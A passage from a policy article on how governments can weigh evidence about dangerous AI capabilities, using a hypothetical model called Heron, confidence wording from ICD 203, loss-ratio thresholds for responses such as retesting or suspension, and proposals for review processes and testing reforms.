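| Positive control | With the same set-up, a reference model completed 19 of 20 tasks that testers knew it could do |
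| Independent repetition | A second laboratory, using its own agent program, got 73 |
| Dissent | One tester thinks Heron had memorised the answers to 11 exercises |
| Stated confidence | See the wording below |

The dissent is useful even if the tester turns out to be wrong. Excluding those 11 exercises, Heron completed 66 of 89, or 74 per cent, so the official can see that the disagreement would not change the verdict. If the file left out the dissent and a newspaper reported it later, the whole result might look unreliable.

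Kaur wrote a longer template, with 22 fields, for tests that find no failures. Its fields include whether a trial means one request or a whole campaign, how many answers the testers collected for each request, how similar the requests are, and which loss ratio and prior odds the testers assumed. If the harm may be too rare for any feasible test to rule out, the developer must say so and name the other evidence it relies on. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

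US intelligence agencies already have rules for expressing confidence. The Director of National Intelligence's 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 ties ordinary words to ranges of probability. "Likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" 80 to 95, and "almost certain" 95 to 99. Analysts must also distinguish facts from assumptions, describe the quality of their sources, and consider other explanations.

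The directive separates how likely something is from how much confidence the analysts have in their own judgement, and forbids them to combine the two in one sentence. For Heron, the file might read:

> Heron is likely to succeed against the networks of small companies. The laboratory has low confidence in this judgement, because none of its exercises included a defender.

A reader who saw only the first sentence might order a restriction, while one who saw both might first order a test with defenders. The officials who said in June they had "proof" about Fable did not give the public a probability or a level of confidence.

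### Matching the response to the evidence

A response's loss ratio, *L*, is the harm it would prevent if Heron is dangerous, divided by the loss it would cause if Heron is safe. The ratio differs between responses. If Heron is safe, a retest takes a few days of staff time, while a suspension deprives every customer of the model. A response is worthwhile when the probability that Heron is dangerous exceeds 1/(1 + *L*). The loss ratios below are illustrations, and an official should replace them with their own estimates.

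| Response | Loss ratio | Worthwhile above | Evidence that would usually be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retest | 100 | 1% | One unrepeated report, or a score without its test conditions |
| Safeguard fix | 19 | 5% | A bypass that the developer can reproduce |
| Limited access | 4 | 20% | Repeated scores above the threshold, and a clear gain over free models |
| Suspension | 1 | 50% | All of this, plus a broad bypass that the developer can't fix quickly, or signs that attackers are using it |

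The earlier chain of four judgements gave about a 30 per cent chance both that Heron would add to what attackers can do and that its safeguards would not contain it. With these loss ratios, that chance would justify limiting access to Heron but not suspending it.

The response also has to fit the problem. Repairing Heron's refusals does not address theft of the weights, and limiting access is impossible once the maker has published them. An official considering an open-weight release should therefore use a higher loss ratio for a delay, since nobody can undo a mistaken release.

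With Fable and Mythos, the government went through these steps in nearly the reverse order, from suspension to limited access to a safeguard fix.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy proposes a closed list of outcomes for a federal review. Officials could let a release proceed, attach conditions, limit deployment, delay it for a fixed time to get more evidence, or restrict it under a named legal power. They would have to give written reasons, and the developer could appeal to another government authority. If time ran out without a decision, the developer could release the model.

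That default would stop officials from blocking a model by not deciding. But a developer could exploit it by delaying testers' access. The government could prevent this by pausing the countdown whenever testers are waiting for something they need from the developer.

### Acting before the evidence is good

Weak evidence can justify a fast response if serious harm might happen before better evidence arrives and the response is easy to reverse. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a newly reported bypass gives any subscriber Heron's full hacking ability, and a retest would settle the question in three days. If the report is right, three days of open access would do 200 units of harm. Suspending Heron would do 1 unit of harm a day. The expected harm is 0.05 × 200, or 10 units, if Heron stays available and 3 units if it is suspended for the three days, so the official should suspend it.

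But the same report wouldn't justify a suspension of several weeks. From the fourth day, the official could have the retest result and should decide on that instead. Weak evidence supports an emergency measure only for as long as it takes to get better evidence, so the order should have an expiry date and specify the test that would end it.

By this standard, the controls on Fable were easier to defend on the day they began than two weeks later. On 26 June the think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that the severity of the vulnerability "remains contested", though a few attempts at a hard task might have shown by then how much the bypass let users do. The shutdown lasted nineteen days by De Mooy's count. Officials could reply that they were also worried about foreign intelligence services getting the models, which retesting a jailbreak could not resolve. If so, the order should have included a different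 condition for ending it, such as better checks on who was using Mythos.

### Proposals to change the process

Limiting access works only if the government gives it to the right people. De Mooy wrote in August 2026 that roughly 100 organisations had early access to leading models and that nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. The October paper from the Federation of American Scientists recommends that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Its other main proposal is to have federally funded research centres assess the models. This follows the government's procedure for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine the services and federal agencies decide whether to approve them. Both are still proposals, but the executive branch could probably adopt them without a new law.

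Two bills proposing broader changes were before Congress when De Mooy wrote in August. According to her, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would introduce independent audits, security testing and transparency requirements for the most advanced systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. Without a new law, the president could make the reviews under Executive Order 14409 compulsory only by using a power that Congress has already granted.

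Audits would make test results more trustworthy, but incident reports might do more to help officials estimate the loss ratio, because officials now have little information on how often models contribute to real harm and how bad it is. De Mooy notes that the audit bill is triggered by the same figure as the 2023 order, 10²⁶ computing operations in training, but that later training can make a model more capable without crossing that line. She would use the figure only to decide which models to examine, and would add tests of dangerous capabilities.

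She also wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, and to announce any restriction promptly. She cites a report that the administration told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models in July, so any such instruction can't have covered all assessments. If it covers American models, the public will see government test results mainly for foreign ones.

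Kaur proposes reforms to the tests themselves. Testers would register in advance the harm they are testing for, the failure rate they hope to detect and the rule for deciding. This would take very little effort. Independent bodies would keep the test questions private and check whether each test's design could support the claim based on it.

De Mooy asks the government to publish the standard of evidence it applies, but does not say how strict it should be. Officials could start by publishing their own version of the response table, with the probability of danger at which they would take each step.
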